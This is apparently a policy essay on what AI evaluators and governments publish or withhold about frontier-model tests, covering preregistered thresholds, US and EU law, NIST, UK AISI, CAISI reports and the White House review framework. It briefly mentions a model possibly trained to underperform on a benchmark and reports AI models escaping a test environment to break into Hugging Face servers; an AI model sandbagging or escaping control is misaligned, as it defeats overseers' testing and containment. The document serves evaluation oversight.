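*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing the text of every test item, the test conditions, and each model's responses and scores whenever this is legal and ethical. To show that this is practical, the paper presents a collection of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items. It also argues that average scores hide faulty items. An item that weak models solve and strong models fail may be broken or may measure something unintended, but only people with results for individual items can notice this.

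Part of this analysis needs the results but not the tasks. The institute could publish a table showing which models solved each of tasks 1 to 200 without revealing what the tasks are. No model would solve a task that rejects every correct solution, but the same could be true of a very hard task, so someone with access to the tasks would have to inspect both kinds. A developer that had secretly logged the questions could use the table to learn which of its model's answers were right. The institute can avoid this by publishing the table only after it has stopped using the tasks.

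*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) also starts from full release but allows exceptions. Under its proposal for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, authors who claim that a frontier model is safe enough would normally publish everything needed to repeat the test. If publication would be dangerous, they would show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and publish a summary, the reasons for each redaction and a statement of what the reviewers saw. If even confidential review is impossible, they could mention the result as background but not use it to claim that a model is below a threshold.

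If governments applied that last rule to release decisions, it would be hardest to meet for tests for biological and nuclear weapons, where secrecy is most justified. But a reviewer with a government security clearance should be able to see nearly all of these tests. The rule would mainly affect developers that let no outsider see their evidence, and it seems right in their case.

*Closed-Source Evaluations*, a short forum post, argues for the opposite extreme. It discusses interpretability tools, which look inside a model for signs of deception, but its reasoning extends to other tests. A tool stops giving reliable warnings once developers train models to avoid setting it off. The post therefore proposes giving new tools only to trusted evaluators, who would tell a developer that its model had failed but not what had failed. Developers could then no longer use failures as feedback and would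 have to anticipate problems.

Withholding the reason for a failure has serious drawbacks. A developer that knows only that its model failed cannot tell which safeguard to add, and neither the developer nor outsiders can challenge a mistake. The post leaves open how to monitor the evaluators. A commenter adds that evaluators are too weak compared with the big developers to announce an unexplained failure unless strong regulation backs them.

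Giving a developer only a pass or fail verdict also doesn't stop it from retesting until the model passes. Suppose a model must score below 50% on hacking tasks to pass, but can solve 52% of such tasks and so should fail. On 200 randomly chosen tasks, it would still pass by luck about 26% of the time. If the developer can retest the unchanged model twice on new tasks, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 60%. Limiting the number of attempts and publishing all of them matters more than hiding the reason for failure. With those rules in place, the institute can tell the developer which kind of attack the model was good at without revealing any tasks.

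### What the law requires

The main duties in California's SB 53 (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) fall on developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's governor signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, to align the act with California's law. The amendments take effect on January 1, 2027.

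The relevant part of the European Union's voluntary code of practice is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which the Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2, 2026.

| | California and New York | EU code |
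|---|---|---|
| Public at all times | The developer's safety framework, including how it sets and assesses thresholds | A summary of the framework, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Public by the time of release | Summaries of risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' involvement | A summary of the report on the model, under the same condition |
| For the government only | Summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models, normally every three months | The full framework and the full report, with all relevant test results and at least five random samples from each test |
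| What the public version may leave out | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

None of these rules requires a developer to publish a model's evaluation plan before testing the model. The developer could keep the hypothetical plan secret until release day, and even then would have to publish only summaries.

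The laws also leave unclear whether companies must publish the threshold itself. California asks developers to describe how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds", which a company might do without giving a number. New York asks for the description "in detail", so leaving out the number would be harder to defend. A company would also struggle to justify redacting the number, because publishing a figure like 50% does not seem to reveal a trade secret or endanger the public. The EU code requires measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached, but the full version goes to the EU's AI Office. Under the code's deadlines, the office should receive it no later than about a week before release.

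If a developer materially changes its framework, both states require it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that dropped its specific thresholds, as xAI did in 2025, would now have to explain why. But it could still loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and give its reasons four weeks later. A voluntary plan can prevent this delay by requiring the parties to publish any change before they test.

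A safety framework is also easier to enforce than a separate plan. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A developer could make its evaluation plans enforceable by promising in its framework to follow them, though the risk of fines is a reason not to. New York's financial services department can add publication requirements, and the law's examples include "sharing plans and protocols", so the department could probably ask for evaluation plans.

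The states' redaction rule would work well for voluntary plans. A company that removes something from a published document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. Readers then know where the gaps are, and an investigator can later check whether the company was honest about its reasons.

### When to publish

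The terms of a plan are most useful to outsiders if the parties publish them before testing. If the parties first publish a threshold alongside the score, outsiders cannot tell whether it was chosen before the result was known. Early publication also gives outsiders time to object. Charnock and colleagues expect outside reviewers to find badly chosen thresholds if developers share their methods, and finding them is more useful before the release than after it.

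Developers may object that publishing a plan three months before a release tells competitors that a new model is coming. They can reasonably withhold the model's name and release date, but the plan can refer to "the next frontier model" and they can give the dates afterwards. A developer unwilling to publish even this version can instead publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that lets others check later that nobody has changed the document.

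The results should come with a record of how the parties carried out the plan. *IBIB* (2026), by employees of a company that sells AI systems to businesses, describes the company's private test and concedes that readers cannot refute its results. The paper treats three disclosures as the minimum: invented examples from each part of the test, the spread of difficulty, and a record of what happened to each run. For the 200 hacking tasks, such a record would show that the institute discarded eight, and the plan's rule for discarding tasks would help readers judge whether it should have. *Evaluation Cards* adds a timeline of who received the results and when, which would show, for example, that a developer had a month to respond before the public learned of them.

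*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses agreements that let the developer block a report but still require someone to publish the purpose and dates of the assessment. Readers would then know that a report existed and could ask why it had not appeared. When outside evaluators test a model already on the market, the EU code is stricter and normally lets the developer delay their findings by no more than 30 business days.

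The institute can publish the tasks themselves once it no longer needs them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests that researchers who withhold material immediately register that it exists and why they are withholding it, then release it when the risk has fallen or safeguards exist. The plan should name a date or an event for the release, because otherwise the institute could postpone it indefinitely.

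Retiring tasks costs money, but they don't all have to be retired at once. Replacing 50 of the 200 tasks each year would take about 550 hours of expert work, at the 11 hours per problem that Meta's GIM benchmark required. Outsiders could search the 50 retired tasks for faults, and a high fault rate would cast doubt on the other 150. The retired tasks would also give developers patterns to imitate, so the new ones should differ in more than their details. A task that contains a working method of attack should stay secret after it is retired.

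### The invented plan, part by part

The table applies these arguments to the plan for 200 hacking tasks. Some parts from the first section appear in two rows because their outline and details need different treatment.

| Part | Who may see it | When it becomes public | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, in outline | Everyone | Before testing | Outsiders can point out risks the plan has missed |
| Risk, in detail | Institute and security-cleared reviewers | Never, while it could help an attacker | It names real weak points |
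| Claim | Everyone | Before testing | Readers can judge whether the test supports it |
| Method and effort | Everyone | Before testing, with the actual effort added later | A low score means little if the testers hardly tried |
| Exact prompts and settings | Institute and outside reviewer | With the retired tasks | They could help later models recognise the test |
| Five example tasks, never scored | Everyone | Before testing | They show the kind of task without spoiling any |
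| The 200 tasks, answers and scripts | Institute and outside reviewer | After retirement, if harmless | Developers could train on them |
| Scoring formula and rule for discarding tasks | Everyone | Before testing | Nobody can adjust the count afterwards |
| Threshold and consequences | Everyone | Before testing | Outsiders can check whether the developer kept its promise |
| Testers, funding and access | Everyone | Before testing | Readers can see conflicts of interest |
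| Dates | Institute and developer at first | Agreement date before testing, the rest with the results | The release date is commercially sensitive |
| Score, uncertainty, discarded tasks and all attempts | Everyone | With the results, no later than release | Readers can compare the decision with the plan |

The developer will object most to not seeing the 200 tasks, because it then has to accept a score it cannot check. The institute can partly address this objection by having an outside reviewer look for faulty tasks before the test. If the developer still disputes the score, the institute can show it a sample of the tasks the model solved and then retire them. Replacing each retired task takes about 11 hours of work.

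### Scores just below the threshold

Publishing a threshold, such as a score of 50%, lets outsiders notice if a company's models repeatedly score just below it. Publication doesn't make it easier for the developer to aim for 49%, because the developer would know the threshold anyway.

Keeping the tasks secret makes it risky for a developer to aim just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and a developer weakens its model until it solves 49% of the developer's own practice tasks. On 200 new tasks of equal difficulty from the institute, the model would still score 50% or more by chance about four times in ten. A developer that wants to be confident of passing therefore has to stay well below the threshold. If it had the institute's tasks, it could aim for the model to solve exactly 99 of them.

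A safety margin also helps. If a model solves 98 of the 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 56%, so the result gives little assurance that the true rate is below 50%. The plan could require the whole interval to be below the threshold, so that a model would pass only if it solved 86 tasks or fewer. The EU code requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessment, including the chance that testers did not draw out a model's full ability. The parties should publish the margin with the threshold so that they can't argue about its size after they have seen the score.

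The stricter rule would delay some safe models. A model that can solve 45% of such tasks would fail more often than it passed, even though it is below the threshold. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the harm would be and how long the delay would last. The parties can decide this more honestly before either has a result to defend.

### Risk descriptions that help attackers

The first row of the plan is difficult because the people best placed to criticise it need some of the detail that an attacker would want. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models give away dangerous biomedical information, offers one way to divide such material. Its public release is to include the categories of risk, the scale for judging how harmful an answer is, and cleaned-up descriptions of its 24 scenarios, with abstract placeholders for restricted substances, quantities and procedures.

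A public version of the hacking plan could name the attacker and the target but leave out the equipment, the security flaws and the order of steps. An engineer reading it could still point out that stealing a password would be easier, but could not say whether the flaws in the tasks resemble those in real power stations.

Only people who see the full version can answer that question, so the institute should show it to a few engineers from power companies under a confidentiality agreement. It can then publish their number, their qualifications, the question they answered and their conclusion. If the institute cannot find an outsider who is allowed to see the full version, it should say so next to the score.

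## How government testing bodies divide what they publish from what they hold back

The American standards institute NIST publishes the plan for its face recognition tests but keeps the test images secret, much as the previous section proposes for hacking tasks. Government bodies that test frontier AI models are less consistent. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes tools, descriptions of its tests and some results, but apparently not the plans it writes beforehand. In August 2026, the White House finished a framework for reviewing AI models before release. It showed the framework to companies but declined to publish it.

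### NIST's face recognition tests

Companies and universities send NIST their face recognition software, and NIST measures how often it makes mistakes. *Still Face 1:1 Verification Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) sets out the rules for software that decides whether two photographs show the same person. It specifies which computers NIST will use, how developers must package their software, how fast the software has to run and what NIST will report. It highlights every change since the previous version.

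The developer sends NIST a compiled program, which people cannot easily read, and NIST runs it on its own machines. This lets NIST withhold its images and the developer withhold its source code. The program must not contact a server or write to any outside file. It must give the same answer to the same input whatever it has processed before, so it cannot learn from the images during the test. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, warn that if NIST catches a program trying to open a connection, it will stop all of that organisation's tests and delete its reports. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Patrick Grother calls testing on unseen images the gold standard because it "reduces the opportunities to cheat".

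A developer can still learn something about a secret test from its scores. If it could submit a new version every day, it would keep only the changes that raised its score and gradually fit its software to images it had never seen. Grother and colleagues give this as a reason for limiting submissions. The tests now have new names, but developers may still submit only once every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), last updated in 2025. An institute that retests an AI model after every repair faces the same problem and would need either a similar limit or a supply of new tasks.

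NIST tells developers what kinds of photograph to expect. It refers them to the international standard for passport photos, and to public collections that resemble its mugshots and news pictures. It also tests software on images from child exploitation cases, which it cannot share and which are illegal to possess in most countries. It describes what makes the faces in these images hard to recognise: the children may be any age up to 17, their heads may be tilted or partly covered, and the resolution varies widely. Developers can then prepare for those difficulties without seeing the images. An AI institute could likewise describe what makes dangerous hacking or biology tasks difficult without releasing the tasks.

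NIST posts the results for all software that completes the tests, under the developer's name. A company therefore cannot enter several versions and reveal only the best, as Meta reportedly did on Chatbot Arena. The reports give error rates overall and for different groups of people and types of image, and NIST archives older reports.

Face recognition is an easier case than frontier AI for three reasons. The software runs offline on NIST's own servers, whereas testers usually reach an unreleased AI model through its developer's systems, where the developer could record the questions. Face recognition companies want high scores, so they have no reason to hide what their software can do. NIST also reports error rates without setting a pass mark for products to go on sale, so its tests are no precedent for publishing or withholding a release threshold.

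### What the UK institute publishes

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that by October 2024 the AI Security Institute had released Inspect, its software for writing and running tests, and published results for four large language models from major companies. The article also describes the institute's methods: automated questions, multi-step tasks for agents, attempts by experts to get past a model's safeguards, and studies that compare people working with and without AI.

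The article also explains how one stage of testing leads to the next. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting. If they suggest a worrying increase in ability, the institute spends another week or two on tests with more human involvement, and the most serious cases get several weeks of expert attention. The article does not give the scores that would trigger the next stage, so a reader could not tell whether the institute had skipped a stage it should have carried out.

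Publishing tools lets other governments use them. The American testing centre CAISI built its own version of a hacking benchmark in Inspect, and used a version of a science benchmark that the British institute had published. Sharing software reduces the number of unexplained differences between two institutes' results, and does not reveal test answers to developers unless somebody publishes those too.

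The institute prepares its own evaluations in advance, through the preregistration described in the first section. The preregistration document covers the risk, the tasks, the human results used for comparison, the scoring, the analysis and the form of the headline statements. This includes most of the rows in the invented plan, from the risk down to the scoring. Research directors and external advisers give feedback on the document.

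The institute says preregistration helps it save time, align its team and improve quality. It does not mention publishing its preregistration documents, so outsiders cannot compare a finished report with the plan behind it. The documents also do not appear to include a threshold with consequences. The institute eventually wanted to "clearly define in advance" which results would count as above a threshold, but when it wrote the article it had only begun to identify the abilities that such thresholds should cover. It also considered the science too immature for an outside test to certify that a model is safe.

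Publishing a preregistration alongside the final report, with the tasks and sensitive details removed, would have few drawbacks for the institute because testing would already be over. Readers could see which headline statements the institute had expected to make and which analyses it added later.

### What it withholds, and from whom

The institute says it needs secrecy because its staff handle commercial information about unreleased models and know how people could misuse models or remove their safeguards. It therefore divides staff into groups with access to different material, and uses code names for each large AI company and each pre-release test.

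The institute also wants to keep its full testing methodology from the developers. In October 2024 it was still working out how to tell them about findings that might affect national security. A developer may therefore have to act on a finding without fully knowing how the institute reached it, so it is more important that the institute's external advisers can see the evidence.

In July 2026, the institute (UK AISI) came closer to announcing a test before running it. It published results from hacking tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and said it intended to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same basis once the company released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it. The announcement gave the model, the approximate date and the kinds of test: short tasks at four levels of difficulty, and simulated networks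 for the model to attack. It set no threshold or consequence, and the results could not have delayed the model's release because the institute meant to test it afterward.

A joint report with the American centre followed on July 23, a few days before the weights were due. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much a public report can explain without giving away a test. One exercise, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The report also lists what the simulation lacks, such as active defenders and any penalty for setting off an alarm. This lets a company's security staff judge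 how far the result applies to their own network without a list of the 32 steps.

The report is less informative about the American models. Its text gives their results as group averages, which don't show how each company's model performed. The report explains that these models were also tested with some safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but ordinary users would not get the same help.

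The testers relied solely on a public benchmark, ExploitBench, for the part of the assessment that estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability. In ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Carnegie Mellon University has published the benchmark, so Moonshot could have trained Kimi K3 on it. But leaked answers would normally raise a score, and Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Contamination is therefore a poor explanation for its low result. Deliberately training the model to fail the benchmark could explain it, and testers could rule that out only by using unpublished tasks.

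### What the American centre published

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the reports discussed here appeared under the old name. Before June 2026 it regularly published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and, in November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking. It also worked on general guidance, including NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's summary, a companion document, NIST AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis. Outsiders can use such guidance to judge a test's method, but not to learn what the government has planned for a particular model.

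CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows in detail how the centre separates what it publishes from what it withholds. For each main benchmark, it explains what the test measures, how CAISI calculates the score and whether the test is public. The table gives three models' scores on four of the tests.

| Test | What the model does | Available to the public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
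|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes bugs in real software | Yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench | Rewrites a program in another language | No | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| CTF-Archive | Solves hacking exercises | Yes | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| ExploitBench | Turns software flaws into attacks | Yes | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, described its model's coding ability as roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI disagreed because the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own uncontaminated programming test. The results in the table are consistent with CAISI's view, since GLM-5.2 is 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on the public programming test and 19 points behind on the private one. We would expect a wider gap on the private test if developers had trained on the public one, but the two tests also require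 different skills. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on the public test and loses to it by 17 points on the private one, so the choice of task could account for much of the difference.

A reader cannot investigate further, because CAISI describes PortBench in only two sentences, which omit the number of programs in the test and any evidence that the scores predict useful programming ability. CAISI describes its private test of dangerous biology questions just as briefly, but has a better reason to. It could safely disclose as much about PortBench as it does about its private test of whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks. For that test, it discloses that there are 30 requests, what kinds of attack they cover and that each has a clearly malicious purpose.

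The public tests were useful even though models may have trained on them. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two public benchmarks to check that it had set the model up correctly, which it could not have done with a test Z.ai had never run. An institute can therefore use public tests to check its setup and secret tests to measure ability.

CAISI could also keep its private questions from Z.ai because it downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. An institute can protect its questions this way when testing any model with public weights, but for an unreleased model it usually depends on the developer for access.

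Because CAISI published scores as well as verdicts, outsiders could also notice a small discrepancy and ask about it. CAISI's first report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, while the joint report on Kimi K3 gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% and does not explain the change. The difference does not affect the conclusion that Kimi K3 is stronger, but one that size could matter for a model near a release threshold.

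### The reported order to stop publishing

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The Commerce Department then removed the announcement from its website without explanation, as The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports. In June, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

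In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI continue publishing as far as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He also supported a role for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, and wanted it to work with CAISI.

If the pause happened as reported, it did not stop all publication for long. According to NIST (2026), the assessment of GLM-5.2 came out on July 17, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed six days later. Both concern Chinese models, so they do not show whether the government would have allowed a report on an unreleased American one.

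CAISI may have dropped some subjects from its reports. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Department in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its 2025 AI plan, the administration had told CAISI to study this and publish "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 report has sections on general ability, hacking, agent security and safeguards, but none on censorship.

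An outsider cannot tell from the missing section alone whether CAISI ran the tests and withheld the results, or did not run them. If CAISI had published a list of planned tests in advance, outsiders would have known which was true without seeing any of the prompts. The centre would also have had to explain why it had dropped a subject.

The centre's current remit does not determine how much it will publish. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the lead on "unclassified evaluations" of risks to national security, but an unclassified document can still go unpublished, as the dispute over the White House framework shows.

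### A framework that companies have seen and the public has not

The executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It also calls for a voluntary framework, which it does not classify. Under the framework, developers would let the government examine covered frontier models for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company received them. The government and developers would also choose "trusted partners", organisations that would receive a model before the public does.

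The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that the director also helps set the standard, and that the order contains no public definition for checking the decision. Even developers learn the threshold only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

*AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the American law firm Cooley, contrasts the classified process with the EU AI Act, which sorts systems by risk using public criteria. Under one criterion, the act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Any developer can therefore work out whether the rules are likely to apply, but the detailed evidence about a model goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets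 at most a summary.

A limit on computing power is easier to publish than one on hacking ability because it reveals nothing about a test, but it is also cruder. The AI Security Institute has used the same link between computing power and ability to choose models for testing, and acknowledges that this could miss some risky ones. A threshold based on ability should catch them, but it depends on tests that someone has to protect. The American government therefore has a better reason than the EU to keep part of its threshold secret, but this doesn't justify leaving companies unsure whether the rules apply to them at all.

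On August 3, a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the administration was talking to many more companies. But the administration would not disclose the framework's contents, and the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Officials went through the framework with companies the next day, and some of its contents soon reached the press. Axios' *Scoop*, citing its sources, reports that the framework applies only to models that have unpublished weights, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose risks to national security, but does not clearly define the last two criteria. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Companies not invited to the meeting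 still did not know the terms.

The framework is voluntary, but companies had reason to take it seriously. On June 12, the Commerce Department's use of export controls had led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide within 90 minutes. The department lifted the controls on June 30. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's release, and its *Complaint* (2026) cites this episode as evidence that the government already decides which models people can use. The Anthropic order came before the framework and under a different legal power, so it does not show what happens to a company that declines a review. Publishing the framework would show outsiders whether it sets any consequence for declining.

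### Requests, a lawsuit and 30 withheld records

The people asking for publication mostly accept that some material should stay secret. On August 3, five Democratic senators requested a public framework and an unclassified answer to their questions within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

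Twenty-eight organisations, ranging from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, wrote to the president on September 9 about the White House's AI framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks him to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but allows for withholding some portions to protect confidentiality or national security. The signatories argue that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and gives those companies more influence over the rules. They add that Congress needs to see the framework while writing its own.

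"Operational details" could include things worth protecting, such as where the government stores an unreleased model. In its lawsuit, Protect Democracy asked specifically for the framework's text, the terms and participants, and the process for granting access, and explicitly excluded the classified tests and the threshold. The group first requested the records on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people ask federal agencies for documents, and sued on September 1.

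Protect Democracy also argues in its complaint that secrecy hampers safety research. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts about six weeks later. Protect Democracy objects that researchers working on this problem cannot find out whether the government's review covers it. A one-line description of the risk would be enough to tell them, and would reveal little to an attacker now that the detailed accounts are public.

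In September, the parties narrowed the request to four categories: the framework, the legal authority for it, the trusted partners, and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a related programme that collects reports of software flaws. On October 30, the government replied that it had found 30 records and would withhold all of them in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of the withheld records.

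| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015; privileged government communications |
| A draft executive order of May 24, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; the 2015 act; confidential business information |

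The government claims that releasing the national security material could cause "grave damage". That exemption covers only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The privilege for internal deliberations also looks weaker when applied to a finished framework that officials have shown to companies than to a draft or a lawyer's advice. But the index describes the documents only briefly, and a judge who sees them may find reasons to withhold them that outsiders cannot. By November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

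The business information exemption is easier to understand, because the government says the names of the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that AI companies supplied. Publishing the names could reveal a company's customers to its competitors. But that does not explain why the government should also withhold any rules the framework may contain for choosing partners.

### The case for secrecy

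The best argument for the government's position is that adversaries would learn what it checks. A classified hacking test may draw on weaknesses the NSA has found in real systems, or on methods it knows foreign hackers use. A list of the tested abilities would show a hostile government what the United States fears most. Its omissions might be even more useful, because they would suggest where a model could be dangerous without anyone noticing. Even a short framework could contain such clues, and an intelligence service could combine them with other information in ways its writers did not foresee.

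Withholding details can also protect the model itself. An unreleased model with strong hacking abilities would be worth stealing, and The Next Web reports that several federal officials have publicly worried that early government access could attract foreign spies. A thief who knew the names of the trusted partners would know which other organisations hold a copy or can use one. This is a stronger reason for withholding the names than protecting customer lists, and it would also justify removing details of the storage sites and security systems from a public version.

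These arguments support keeping the tests, the partners' names and the security details secret, but they are much weaker for the rest of the terms. A foreign government gains little by learning how long a review lasts, which office makes the decision, whether a developer can appeal or what happens if it refuses. The reported exclusion of open models is a policy, and publishing it would not help anyone pass or evade a hacking test. NIST has published the rules of its face recognition tests for years without publishing the images, and CAISI described its private tests in public reports.

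Officials can trust a group of companies with information that they would not give to a foreign government, and confidential sharing normally works this way. But sources described the main terms to reporters soon after the August meeting, so a foreign intelligence service has probably read those too. The exact wording is most of what remains secret, and a smaller developer would need it to comply, as would a court to decide whether the government followed its own rules.

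The threshold is the hardest part to divide. If the threshold were a score of 50% on a classified test, publishing that figure would reveal almost nothing about the tasks. But if officials also published each model's score, foreign governments could track how close American models were to abilities that the NSA considers dangerous. Publishing a threshold described in words, such as the ability to break into a particular kind of equipment, would reveal what officials were worried about. The government could reasonably keep such details classified and publish only the general type of ability and the fact that it had set the threshold before testing the model.

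Keeping the threshold from developers is harder to defend, because even the economic case for secret tests assumes that developers know the pass mark. The NSA could confidentially tell every developer under review what kind of result would make its model a covered model.

A public framework with a classified annex would meet most of these concerns. The senators suggested the same form for the administration's reply to them. The framework is only seven pages long, so removing the sensitive passages should not take much work. The government says that no part can be separated from the rest, and outsiders cannot test that claim unless a court disagrees.

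### British and American choices, by audience

The British institute and the White House both withhold material, but they withhold different things from different people.

| Audience | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 | White House framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the tested model | Discusses the model with the institute, but does not get its full methods | Could not record the private questions, because CAISI ran the model itself | Can see the terms if invited, and the threshold "as appropriate" |
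| Other developers | Can use the published tools and read the published results | Can run the public tests and read all the reported scores | Know the terms only if officials have briefed them |
| Public | Gets descriptions of methods and some results | Gets results, settings and short descriptions of the private tests | Has the executive order and press reports |
| Attackers and foreign governments | Can read whatever the public can | Can read whatever the public can | Can read whatever the public can, plus anything they steal |

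Both governments keep test content from the public, but they differ in how they handle the terms. The British institute is most careful about what it reveals to developers, which could train a model on the tests, and about information that would help someone misuse a model. It gives the public a fairly good account of how it works. The White House has briefed large developers on terms that it refuses to show the public, even though the public cannot train a frontier model to pass the tests.

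The comparison is somewhat unfair to the United States. The British institute describes its tests as advice and as a check on what companies claim, whereas an American review could affect who gets a model and when. Officials with that power may worry more about companies and foreign governments exploiting the rules. But that power also gives the public a stronger claim to know the rules, because a mistake could keep a useful model from everyone or let a dangerous one through.

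Neither government publishes a complete plan before it tests a model. If the British institute ran the hypothetical hacking evaluation the way it described its work in 2024, it would write most of the plan in advance and have outside advisers comment on it. But the public would see only what the institute chose to report afterwards. Under the White House framework, even the developer might not know that 100 solved tasks would count against it.

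## Keeping withheld tests secret while they are in use

A testing institute that never publishes its hacking tasks can still reveal them to a developer as soon as testing begins, because an unreleased model usually runs on its developer's servers. The developer could then store the tasks in request logs, debugging records, or data that it later uses for training.

Running a hacking test exposes more than its questions to the developer. The model issues a command, reads what the simulated computer returns and decides what to do next, and all of this text passes through the developer's servers. A log of a successful attempt therefore contains a worked solution. The institute can keep the grading scripts to itself, because the model doesn't need them.

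In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) recommend treating a test as leaked once anyone has sent it to a model over a network. They wrote the paper at Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts machine-learning competitions, and they propose such competitions as the alternative. Under their rule, the institute would need 200 new tasks for every model. Whether it can safely reuse tasks depends on how well it can stop the developer from keeping them.

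### What each side has to hide

The institute could avoid the exposure by running the model itself, but the developer has secrets too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the conflict in terms of sets. Each side has private information, *P*, and needs certain information from the other, *R*. There is a privacy problem if either side's *P* overlaps with the other's *R*, and the problem is mutual if both overlaps exist.

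In the invented plan, the developer wants to protect the model's weights and the details of its safeguards, but the institute needs to run a version without those safeguards. The institute wants to protect its tasks. The developer doesn't need to read them, but it wants to be sure the testers are staying within the agreed limits, and the obvious way to check is to watch what they send.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that current practice protects developers much better than evaluators. Outside testing is mostly voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's privacy terms can refuse them without consequence. Even most technical proposals for private audits assume that the developer can see the whole audit.

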